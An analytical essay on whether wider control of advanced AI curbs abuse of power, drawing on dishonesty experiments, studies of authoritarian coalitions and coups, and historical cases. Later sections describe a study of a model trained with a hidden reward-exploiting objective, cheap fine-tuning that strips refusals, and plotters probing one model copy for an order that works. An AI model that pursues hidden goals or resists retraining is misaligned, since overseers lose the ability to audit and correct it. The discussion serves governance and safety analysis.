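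Partners also influenced each other. Among first players who reported a six in every round, 68% had a partner who claimed a match in every round, compared with 26% among the other first players. Both players were extreme liars of this kind in about 12% of pairs, whereas about 6% would be expected by chance. Lying also increased as the game went on. So partners did not decide independently, even though they had met only for a simple game and shared no ideology or adviser. The simplest argument for widening a group assumes that its members do decide independently.

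The dice game gives each player something like a veto, because a lie pays reliably only if both go along. If the second player reports honestly, the pair will usually earn nothing. Leib and colleagues cite several experiments in which people lied more when they collaborated than when they worked alone, although in theory the veto should make joint lying rarer. One explanation is that a lie feels more acceptable when somebody else also benefits. If so, adding a second decision-maker makes each person more willing to do wrong, and it protects against abuse less than the veto alone would suggest.

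It is not known whether a third person makes any further difference. Leib and colleagues estimate that groups of three lied 1.2 points more than pairs on a scale from 0 (honesty) to 100 (the largest possible lie), but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 17 points less to 20 points more. The data included hardly any groups larger than three.

Other factors had clearer effects. Groups lied about 17 points less when the money came from other participants or a charity instead of the experimenters' budget. In one experiment, researchers identified people who tended to follow rules and people who tended to break them, then paired each person with someone of the same kind. Pairs of rule-breakers scored 41, compared with 16 for pairs of rule-followers. Who joins a deciding group may therefore matter more than how many do, provided that someone can tell the two kinds of people apart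 before they have any power.

The overall averages are less trustworthy than results from a single game. Groups scored about 33 on the dice game and about 9 on a task in which they reported how many puzzles they had solved, so an average across tasks depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) make this criticism of a different meta-analysis of dishonesty. They argue that such averages are often meaningless because they combine results that cannot sensibly be combined. The objection applies much less to the finding that partners influence each other, because that finding comes from a single game.

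### Leaders with more followers and more options

A separate line of research looks at what happens to one person who gains power over others. In Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, the first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, of whom 162 became leaders at random. Each leader chose how to pay himself or herself and the followers, who had no say. A leader could keep the default payments, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which brought them 150 points and cost the followers 180. These are the estimated chances that a leader took one of the two harmful options:

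| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These are large differences for a decision that took a few minutes, with the victims sitting in the same room. But the experiment varied more than power. The total loss stayed the same when a leader had three followers instead of one, so each follower lost a third as much. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from each of three people than a lot from one. The fourth option also tripled the possible gain, so it tested the effect of temptation as well as power. The result is still relevant to AI, because someone who controlled an economy could become very rich by taking small amounts from millions of people.

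The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the harmful option. The experimenters told everyone the result. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. In the second stage, some of them gained two more followers, and in the third they could also choose the more profitable harmful option. Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option beforehand, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

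Most of the change came in the third stage. The estimated chance that a newly powerful leader would choose a harmful option in all five decisions rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, and then to 39% with the extra option. The first rise narrowly missed statistical significance. For the other leaders, the chance stayed at around 14%. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone. People who scored high on a personality test for honesty took less at the start, but gaining power changed them just as much as anyone else. This weakens the case for any plan that relies on choosing trustworthy people and then leaving them alone with powerful systems.

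All of these leaders decided alone. The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues show that more power makes a person behave worse, but they did not test whether sharing power makes people behave better, for example by comparing one leader with three who had to agree. It is plausible that sharing helps, because a member who needs the consent of 24 others has less discretion than a sole ruler. Power may also affect how people justify themselves. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, an article from the business school CEIBS, mentions studies in which people with more power switched from judging by rules to judging by outcomes when this suited their own interests.

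Experiencing abuse of power can also make people more accepting of it. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) describes an experiment with small communities in which only one member could punish the others. Participants agreed that it was wrong for that member to contribute too little to the common fund while forcing the rest to contribute more. But powerless participants who experienced this thought it less wrong than those who did not. If a leader moves in small steps, members may therefore come to see the earlier steps as normal, as well as finding each new one too minor to resist.

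### Volunteers and majority votes

The theory of the volunteer's dilemma predicts that the chance of nobody resisting a leader rises with the size of the group. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested this in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), in which the whole group benefited if at least one participant paid a cost. As the theory predicts, each person volunteered less often in a larger group. But contrary to the theory, groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as group size increased.

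Goeree and his co-authors attribute the reversal to randomness in people's choices. Real people do not calculate exactly, and some volunteer when in theory they should wait. In a large group, a little of this randomness greatly reduces the chance that nobody acts. If resisting harms a member a tenth as much as unopposed abuse would, then in theory each of twelve members resists about 19% of the time, which leaves an 8% chance that nobody does. If each resists 30% of the time, the chance falls to just over 1%.

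This is probably the most encouraging laboratory result for widening control, but volunteers in the game lost only a small sum. People may volunteer on impulse when they stand to lose so little, and far fewer would do so if it meant losing a career or going to prison. The result would apply best to a group of decision-makers who could object without risking much.

Experiments on majority voting are less encouraging. In the usual game, one member proposes how to divide a sum of money and the others vote. If the proposal fails, someone makes another, often with less money left to divide. Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman studied groups of five in *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining* (2014). Deals usually paid a bare majority of three and gave the other two little or nothing, much as Riker's theory of minimum winning coalitions suggests.

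Talking made the division more unequal in the voting game. When members could send messages before a proposal, including private ones, those who wanted a place in the majority competed by saying how little they would accept, and the proposer kept more. Talk helped all the sellers in the seller experiments because they gained from the same agreement, but in the voting game it helped some members at the expense of others. Members of a real deciding group would have both kinds of conversation, so open talk may be safer than private talk, although a council cannot stop its members from meeting privately.

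Requiring everyone's agreement protects those who would otherwise get nothing, but it makes delay more likely. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared groups of three and seven in *Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining* (2015). First proposals failed more often in the larger groups, and more often when all the members had to agree than when a majority was enough. This is partly because more people have to say yes, and partly because many people turn down less than an equal share. Participants in the laboratory lose only a few minutes and a little money when a proposal fails, but delay could be dangerous in a crisis over an AI system.

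### What small stakes and student volunteers leave open

Participants in the seller experiment earned about €15 on average, and leaders in the second power experiment earned about $59. No participant could lose a job, seize a country or permanently expel a colleague. Leib and colleagues deliberately left out experiments in which liars faced a penalty, so their results describe how people behave when they feel safe from punishment. Members of a real decision-making group might fear punishment more, or might expect to be powerful enough to escape it.

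Higher stakes could push behaviour either way. In games where partners reported one after the other, such as the dice game, lying rose by about 1.3 points on the 100-point scale for each extra dollar the group could gain. That relationship can't hold at much higher stakes, since lying would reach the top of the scale at well under $100, and it did not appear in the other kinds of game. People offered control over the economy might give in to a temptation they would resist for $20, or they might take the decision more seriously because other people's lives depended on it.

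Experiments with student volunteers may make people look worse than they are. Groups in field studies scored about 27 points lower for lying than groups in the laboratory. Leib and colleagues suggest that people who sign up for experiments may care more about money and less about looking honest. Older groups also lied less, by about half a point for each year of average age. Business experience may matter too. In an experiment on tacit collusion, groups of two sellers colluded more often than groups of three, but among managers the difference was not statistically significant. On the other hand, students in an experiment do not have to compete for powerful positions, and the people who end up controlling AI may be unusually ambitious.

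The most serious gap in this evidence is group size. The seller experiments have at most eight people, and most of the experiments on lying have two. They provide very little evidence about a council of 25 or 100, where members might form parties, hire staff and never speak to most of their colleagues.

### AI systems in place of soldiers and officials

AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might still protect the public if they refused illegitimate orders, as some soldiers and officials have done. Anthropic makes this comparison in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how it wants them to behave. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs used to need, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic.

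Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, for example by winning an election or by fraud. It should also consider whether courts, voters or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly or relying on secrecy. Anthropic also absolutely bans Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever arguments they offer. Most requests will fall well short of that, so a great deal depends on Claude's judgement.

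In the late 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI rules out the use of its models for persecution and mass surveillance, and says it will not allow people to use them to erode participation in civic processes. These rules cover several things a faction would need to do to take or keep power.

AI models may not follow their developers' written rules. Nils Köbis and other researchers tested obedience in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants instructed either another person or an AI model to report die rolls for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, the AI models obeyed more often than the people did. Explicit prohibitions made the models more honest, and prohibitions against the specific kind of cheating worked best.

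That experiment involved small sums and models that developers have since replaced, and a model that will lie about dice might still refuse to help with a coup. But someone plotting a coup would rarely need to mention it to the model. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, whereas an AI system might only receive a request to update the software on some vehicles, reschedule a guard rota or draft a legal opinion on emergency powers, each of which has innocent uses. Human officials face the same problem with paperwork, but they also hear rumours, read the news and talk to colleagues. To test AI systems as a substitute for officials, researchers would have to break a seizure of power into ordinary-looking tasks and find out whether a model recognises their combined purpose.

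A model with a secret loyalty would not refuse, so somebody would have to discover the loyalty beforehand. The closest well-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

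This supports the concern that outside auditors will struggle if a company withholds access. The other three teams' success is weaker evidence that audits would work, because those teams were investigating a single model they had reason to suspect, and its makers hadn't designed it to withstand a determined search. An executive who wanted an army of loyal AI systems would have strong reason to hide his work better, and auditors would have to check many systems without knowing whether any had been compromised.

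### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand refusers

Suppose a general needs 500 soldiers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is more than 99%. Suppose the general instead uses 500 copies of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that training has made the model reliably refuse such an order. Then either all 500 copies refuse or none does, so the chance of any refusal is 1%.

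Real copies differ a little more than this. Models' outputs are partly random, and copies with different tasks or information may reach different conclusions. But the copies are still similar enough that a plotter can try a thousand versions of an order on one copy in private, then send the version that works to all the others. A general could not test orders on his officers this way, because he would reveal the plot to the first honest officer he tried.

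The same similarity could also protect the public. If a model refuses reliably, a plotter cannot get around it by replacing a few people who refuse, as Nixon did to have the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. Every copy will refuse, so his whole army will stop at once. Refusals would be less correlated in a state that uses models from several developers, though models trained on similar data and by similar methods may still share weaknesses.

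### Who can remove the refusal

The most serious objection to relying on AI refusal is that whoever trains a model can remove its tendency to refuse, with little skill or money. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, working as ordinary customers, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, further training on only ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and undid much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers can now monitor what their customers train models to do, but that does not stop a developer's own leaders or a government that has taken possession of the model.

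Anthropic's constitution only partly avoids this problem. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but Anthropic asks it not to use deception or sabotage to prevent the company from retraining it or shutting it down. The company argues that nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good enough to justify such resistance. A model that blocked every attempt to change it would be harder for a corrupt executive to misuse, but also harder for anyone else to correct if its judgement were mistaken.

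Removing a refusal still takes work. Somebody has to prepare the training, run it and deploy the changed model, and a colleague could object at each step. A model that refuses corrupt requests might also refuse to help build a disloyal successor, which would slow down a leader who had already replaced his human researchers. He could use an older model or one less likely to refuse, but it would have to be capable enough for the job.

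Built-in refusal therefore offers much more protection against customers, junior employees and thieves with little time to retrain the model than against the people who direct training. An army officer can dismiss a soldier who disobeys but can't quickly change what the whole army is willing to do, while the owner of an AI workforce might be able to do nearly that. If changing the model requires the agreement of several people with separate interests, a plotter has to win them over before he can use it, but a person who can order the change alone can remove the refusals at any time.

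## What history shows about small and large ruling groups

Members of real ruling groups have always faced risks that players in laboratory games do not, such as going to prison for opposing the leader. Some of these groups shared power for decades, while others ended in one-person rule within a few years. Political scientists have collected data on hundreds of ruling groups, and the records of a few internal disputes are good enough to show why the members acted as they did.

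### How autocrats lose power

Dictators who lose power against their will usually lose it to people close to them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by nonconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
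| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part. The category includes any forced removal by people from the leader's inner circle, government or security forces, such as Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964 by party colleagues, who replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev.

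The 68% is a share of irregular exits only, so it leaves out dictators who died naturally in office, lost an election or handed power to an heir. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a study of leaders who gained or extended power irregularly, cites an estimate by Frantz and Stein that coups account for about a third of all exits in autocracies. That is still more than any other type of exit.

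These figures are partly reassuring about abuse, because a dictator's colleagues can remove him and often do. They are less reassuring about whether a ruling group will stay together. Insiders who depose a leader also may not treat the public any better. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, for example, pushed aside Tunisia's president in 1987 and then ruled for 23 years, until an uprising drove him out.

Leaders also move against their colleagues. In a self-coup, a sitting leader seizes powers that the rules deny him. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 86 of 106 self-coup attempts (81%) between 1945 and 2020 succeeded, compared with only about half of ordinary coup attempts since 1950. The difference is not surprising, since a sitting leader already commands the police and the budget. It may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because a leader who checks whether he could succeed and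 then backs down may not be counted as having made an attempt.

### From shared rule to personal rule

According to Svolik, a dictator often starts as the first among equals, with allies who could depose him if he took too much power. But a rebellion might fail, and the allies often can't tell exactly what he has done, so they may let a small power grab pass. Each successful grab makes him harder to remove, and after several, his allies can no longer threaten him.

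Svolik considers this path possible but unlikely, and expects most dictators to keep contending with their allies. Those who complete it, as Stalin did, rarely fall to insiders. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. The 205 removals therefore probably happened mostly in groups whose members still had some power over their leader. They don't show that members can regain that power after losing it.

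Regular meetings under fixed rules can help the members of a politburo or ruling council exchange information and notice when the leader breaks an agreement, much like the court in Myerson's model. One of the main examples in Svolik's 2012 book was the Chinese leadership, whose chief bodies had begun to meet regularly and follow formal rules after the reforms of the 1980s. However, Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that the Chinese government has since eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

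Written rules are often weak in dictatorships. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that about a third involved open violence. They argue that researchers must explain why anybody obeys an institution before crediting it with any effect. For example, a council's weekly meetings may restrain the leader, or they may happen because he is already too weak to stop them.

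Anne Meng's work on 46 African countries between 1960 and 2010 supports the second possibility. She argues that leaders who take office in a weak position hand real power to others, for example by appointing a vice president who could plausibly replace them, while strong leaders have no need to. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2010, argue that much depends on how united the ruling group is when it takes power. A disciplined party or officer corps can bargain with its leader as a unit. If the group is split into rival factions, the leader can make a separate deal with each and gradually take over appointments and the security service.

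Kaire draws on both lines of work to measure how well elites could act together in 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017. He treats unity as multiplying an elite's power, so it adds nothing where the elite has no power of its own, as in North Korea, but greatly strengthens an elite that holds real offices. He cites Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, who recalled that after his regime admitted new political forces "my power kept increasing", because the old guard realised he had other options. Kaire assumes that unity matters when he constructs the measure, so the measure can't prove that it does. De la Madrid's account still suggests that widening a group can strengthen its leader when the leader chooses who joins.

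Not every ruling group ends in personal rule. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Newson and Trebbi, who argue that many nondemocratic regimes usually consist of factions that cannot defeat each other. Such a balance can last a long time if no faction becomes much stronger or weaker.

### Whether larger coalitions govern better

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who need more supporters to stay in power will spend more on things that benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow tested this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) with data on many countries and found strong support. They reported, for instance, that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest winning coalitions than in those with the smallest.

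Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, however, so any benefit might come from free newspapers or independent courts. Coalition size and democracy scores were so closely related (a correlation of 0.8) that their effects were hard to separate. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) showed that the 2003 book's method did not separate them. The method first removed from the democracy score everything that coalition size could predict. It therefore attributed all the variation that the two measures shared to coalition size, exactly as if the book had left democracy out.

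Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the full democracy score. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with an increase in government spending of about 2.3% of GDP in the original analysis, but a decrease of about 4.5% in the corrected one. Of the 70 results they checked, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. Its estimate of the gain in life expectancy was more than four times too large, and the corrected gain is little more than three years.

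Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than those other elements did for 25 of the 31. These results restore much of the case that coalition size has some effect, but a count of significant results doesn't show how large the effects are.

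The dispute also depends on how researchers measure coalition size, since nobody has a list of the people whose support each ruler needs. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) uses data from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. Its measure averages four ratings: how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether the next leader must come from a family, an army or a single party. This measure generally predicted 30 kinds of government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type, even among nondemocracies alone.

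The result for nondemocracies matters most here because it suggests that coalition size makes some difference even without real elections. But three of the four ratings concern parties and elections, which most people would call democracy. In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 experts to measure directly which groups had supported roughly 2,000 regimes since 1789. They found that autocratic coalitions varied considerably in size and that institutions explained only part of the variation, so measures built from institutions contain substantial error.

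This whole literature compares rulers who answer to a few dozen people with rulers who answer to millions. It supports the view that needing the consent of millions improves policy, though probably by less than the 2003 book claimed. It provides very little evidence about the effect of expanding a council from 5 seats to 25, because both sizes would count as tiny coalitions in any of the datasets.

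### Broad support and long survival

Regimes backed by more social groups last longer, according to *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026), which summarises research on data from 1789 to 2020. An otherwise average regime backed by only one group has about a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year. With ten or more groups, the chance is below 4%, even if the number of supporters is the same. If those yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, about 65% of the single-group regimes would break down, compared with about a third of those backed by ten or more groups.

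This protection is mostly against outsiders. Larger coalitions made popular uprisings less likely, but the research found no such effect on military coups or self-coups. A larger coalition therefore seems to do little to stop members of a ruling group from plotting against each other. However, the brief also says that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups, which fits poorly with the finding on coups.

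Supporting a regime also involves much less than belonging to its ruling group. Peasants or the middle class count as a support group if the regime would be in danger without them, even if they take no part in decisions. Kiflemariam and Knutsen warn that including more groups can prolong authoritarian rule. A regime that buys off its most likely opponents may last longer because fewer people are left to resist its abuses.

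Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that members of a middle-sized coalition do worst, because their private rewards are small and the leader still keeps much of the money. They may welcome either an expansion or a purge they survive. If this is right, a group that widens slowly could become less stable before it becomes more stable. The calculations of Acemoglu and colleagues suggest the same pattern for a different reason.

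### Rival security forces

Many rulers keep a presidential guard, an armed police force or a militia to balance the regular army. This is a rough historical counterpart to giving several parties their own capable AI systems. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data from many countries with 16 case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who balanced the army this way. In an interview about her later book (*6+1 Questions*, Duck of Minerva), she describes using more than 2,200 sources to compile a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

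However, rival forces did not make coup attempts rarer, and De Bruin says in an interview with Hamilton College that they sometimes provoke new ones. This could cancel out the protection they provide. In a hypothetical case, if a presidential guard cut the success rate from 50% to 30% but raised the number of attempts from four to seven, the ruler would still face about two successful coups. De Bruin concludes that rival forces do help rulers survive. But a ruler's survival can lead to repression. After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, President Erdoğan purged the army and the civil service and arrested political opponents.

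De Bruin also found that coups failed against divided forces because some soldiers had a reason to fight back. This mattered more than the plotters' difficulty in coordinating with several commands, which Singh's theory would predict. A guard whose pay and status depend on the ruler will lose both if the army takes over. For AI, this suggests that separate systems protect a group only if their owners would lose something by standing aside. It also means that attempts would continue, and an attempt with advanced weapons could do great damage even if it failed.

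### The Soviet leadership in June 1957

On 18 June 1957, Khrushchev went to what he thought was a routine meeting of the Soviet government and found that most of his colleagues wanted to remove him as head of the Communist Party. Seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, were against him, including Vyacheslav Molotov, Georgy Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich, who had all been close to Stalin. His opponents complained that he made important decisions alone and announced rash economic targets. Several also had personal reasons, because he was exposing crimes they had taken part in and breaking up the ministries that gave them their power.

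Khrushchev had lost a simple vote in the Presidium, but he insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him, because it had elected him. This larger body, with about 130 voting members, formally stood above the Presidium but normally approved its decisions. Members already in Moscow demanded a full session. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, sent military aircraft to fetch others from the provinces, and the head of the KGB also helped. The session opened on 22 June and lasted a week.

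The Central Committee sided overwhelmingly with Khrushchev. Zhukov read out evidence that Molotov and Kaganovich had approved tens of thousands of executions under Stalin. Many members had other reasons to support Khrushchev, who had promoted many of them and had given regional officials more power by breaking up the Moscow ministries. Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich lost their seats, along with Dmitri Shepilov, a junior member who had joined them.

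Widening the decision from eleven people to about 130 reversed it, and probably prevented a return to power by men responsible for many deaths. It is harder to see the larger body as an impartial check. Khrushchev had signed arrest lists of his own in the 1930s, and the session examined his record much less closely than his rivals'. Most members sided with their own patron. In the simple voting models, 130 people who owe their jobs to one man count as far fewer than 130 independent judgements.

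Khrushchev then removed his remaining rivals one at a time. Zhukov, who had saved him in June, lost his posts in October. Nikolai Bulganin, the head of government, had voted with the seven but at first kept his position, which helped to hide how large the revolt had been. Khrushchev took that position himself in March 1958. The Presidium grew from eleven full members to fifteen after the crisis, but most of the new members were his supporters, so its larger size hid the growing concentration of power.

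Molotov and Malenkov were not killed after they failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Malenkov was sent to run a power station in Kazakhstan. Four years earlier, the same leadership had arrested Lavrentiy Beria and then had him shot. Perhaps it was harder to execute the losers after a dispute in front of 130 people, or perhaps leaders who had survived Stalin had realized that killing the losers put all of them in danger.

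Khrushchev could still be removed. Over the next few years he introduced compulsory turnover in party posts and split the regional party organisations in two, which threatened the same officials who had rescued him. When Brezhnev and others moved against him in October 1964, they sounded out the Central Committee in advance, and this time he had nobody to appeal to. The Central Committee was able to check him because he needed provincial officials to run the country. It did so when its members' own jobs were at risk, and the harm he did to outsiders seems to have mattered less.

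### One deputy's veto in Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth tried nearly the opposite arrangement. Nobles elected its king, and the lower house of its parliament, the Sejm, had well over a hundred noble deputies who were expected to make decisions unanimously. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let a session continue past its legal limit of six weeks. His colleagues were angry but accepted that he had the right. By later custom, any deputy could end a session this way, a right that became known as the liberum veto, or free veto. Because all the laws of a session passed or failed together, a single objection also cancelled everything already agreed.

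Roughly a third of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. In the last thirty years of this period, under Augustus III, only one session succeeded. Even if each of 170 deputies had just a 0.5% chance of breaking up a session, it would reach its end only about 43% of the time.

Great landowners used poorer nobles as agents, and foreign governments paid deputies to stop measures they disliked. The liberum veto let a foreign king block a law by bribing one deputy, when majority rule would have required him to win over half the chamber. The country could not raise taxes for a larger army, and a settlement of 1717 had limited the army to about 24,000 men. Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 by 1740. Because the veto served their interests, Russia and Prussia worked to preserve it, and in 1768 Russia made the Sejm accept it as a permanent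 law.

Nobles defended the veto as a protection against tyranny, and they had a point. No Polish king made himself an absolute ruler, while kings in France, Prussia and Denmark did. But the veto protected only the people who had a vote. Most of the population were peasants, many of them serfs under the nobles' control, and the veto did nothing to stop the nobles from abusing them.

Members who cannot act under the official rule will look for a way around it. Polish nobles could form a confederation, a temporary league whose assemblies decided by majority. One such assembly abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. By then Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken nearly a third of the country. Russia invaded in 1792, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest.

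The veto was not the only cause. Devastating wars in the seventeenth century had already ruined much of the country, and a state whose richest families kept private armies might have been paralysed under any voting rule. Still, the case gives a good idea of the harm unanimity does when it applies to every decision and outside rivals are ready to take advantage. It is much weaker evidence against requiring unanimity for a few dangerous acts, such as expelling a member, because the Polish nobles needed everyone's consent even to pay their soldiers.

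### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy. An American committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would be allowed to do less dangerous work under licence.

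The committee, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors alone could police nationally owned plants. The same equipment could serve power stations or weapons, so inspectors would have had to judge a government's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, any national mine or enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

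President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. On 14 June he told the commission that punishment for violators must be certain, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would wait until a working system of control was in place before it stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and settle the details of control later. Under his proposal, the veto would remain.

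The two governments disagreed about inspection. Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors in their mines and factories would be spies identifying targets for an attack. The Americans feared that a ban without inspectors would encourage countries to build bombs in secret. Stalin was already doing so, and his scientists started up their first reactor on 25 December 1946.

The order of the steps was at least as difficult. If the Americans disarmed first, nothing would stop the Soviet Union from continuing its programme. If the Soviet Union opened up first, the Americans could find a reason to keep their bombs while knowing much more about their rival. Even if both sides had been perfectly honest, the United States would still have known how to build the weapon. This is close to the commitment problem Fearon describes.

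Soviet leaders saw that most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so giving up the veto would have let that majority decide when the Soviet Union deserved punishment. Acheson thought it was pointless for Baruch to fight over the veto, because if a great power broke the agreement and began to build bombs, the others would have to consider war, and a United Nations vote would make little difference.

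At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the vote had no practical effect. Talks continued without success, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin wanted a bomb, and Truman did not want to give up American ones on trust. The Soviet Union could also expect to catch up within a few years without an agreement. A country with no hope of catching up might have accepted worse terms, but the leading country would then have had less reason to offer any. The planners of 1946 could at least monitor a physical material, uranium, which has to be mined, whereas a thief can copy the finished files of an AI model.

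From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer its rivals. This is some evidence that a single holder of a powerful weapon may show restraint. But it is weak evidence about how a country with a decisive lead would act, because in mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, and the Soviet army was the strongest force in Europe.

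### Rulers who chose their groups, and soldiers who could refuse

History offers more evidence on whether larger ruling groups stay large than on whether they abuse power less. Insiders are the usual threat to a dictator, and broad support does little to stop them from plotting. A leader may also fill a bigger council with his own people. The best evidence on abuse concerns governments that answer to millions of voters. The evidence on councils comes from scattered cases, in which members defended their own interests far more reliably than anyone else's.

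Comparisons between regimes can mislead because rulers adjust their coalitions to the dangers they face. To test whether rulers do this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated how likely a coup or a revolution was in each country and year, using the leader's health and time in office, the state of the economy and the existing institutions. They then measured how the coalition's size changed from the year before to two years after. Leaders tended to shrink the coalition when a coup seemed the greater danger and to expand it when a revolution did. The estimated risks predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did.

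A ruler who fears a coup may purge members of the ruling coalition, so a correlation between small coalitions and coups doesn't show that small size causes coups. The data also omit plots that rulers prevented.

Another difficulty would remain even with perfect data, because every ruler in the record needed people to carry out orders. In December 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. According to Svolik, Ceaușescu offered higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. After the protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. In 1957, Khrushchev stayed in power partly because pilots flew his supporters to Moscow.

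The 32 uprisings in Svolik's count would be a poor guide to the risks facing a ruler with an army of obedient machines. The 205 removals by insiders might be a slightly better guide, since colleagues who held some of the controls could still lock him out of the systems. If he alone held the controls, his colleagues would have about as little power to remove him as a crowd would.

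## Who decides about frontier AI today

Most of the people who could deny a leader access to the most capable AI systems work for a few American companies or sit on their boards. Since 2023, companies and governments have added committees, trustees, evaluators and agreements around them. The table shows what each could do in late November 2026.

| Who | Members | What they can block | Who can remove them |
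|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee | 11 directors, nine of them also on the company's board | Any model release, and changes to the company's mission | The Foundation's own directors |
| OpenAI's company board | Chief executive Sam Altman and eight others | Most company decisions | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five seats for people with no financial interest | Nothing directly, but it picks four of seven directors | Mainly fellow trustees, who choose successors |
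| Anthropic's founders | Seven people with one vote each | Any ordinary shareholder vote | No outside shareholder |
| Controlling founders of Meta and SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Mark Zuckerberg; Elon Musk | Almost anything put to shareholders | No other shareholder |
| Evaluators placed inside OpenAI | Staff of four research organisations | Nothing | OpenAI, by ending the arrangement |
| California's attorney general | One elected official | Nothing directly, but he can sue | Voters |
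| White House Accord | Company boards, which handle the audits | Nothing beyond their existing powers | Whoever appoints each board |

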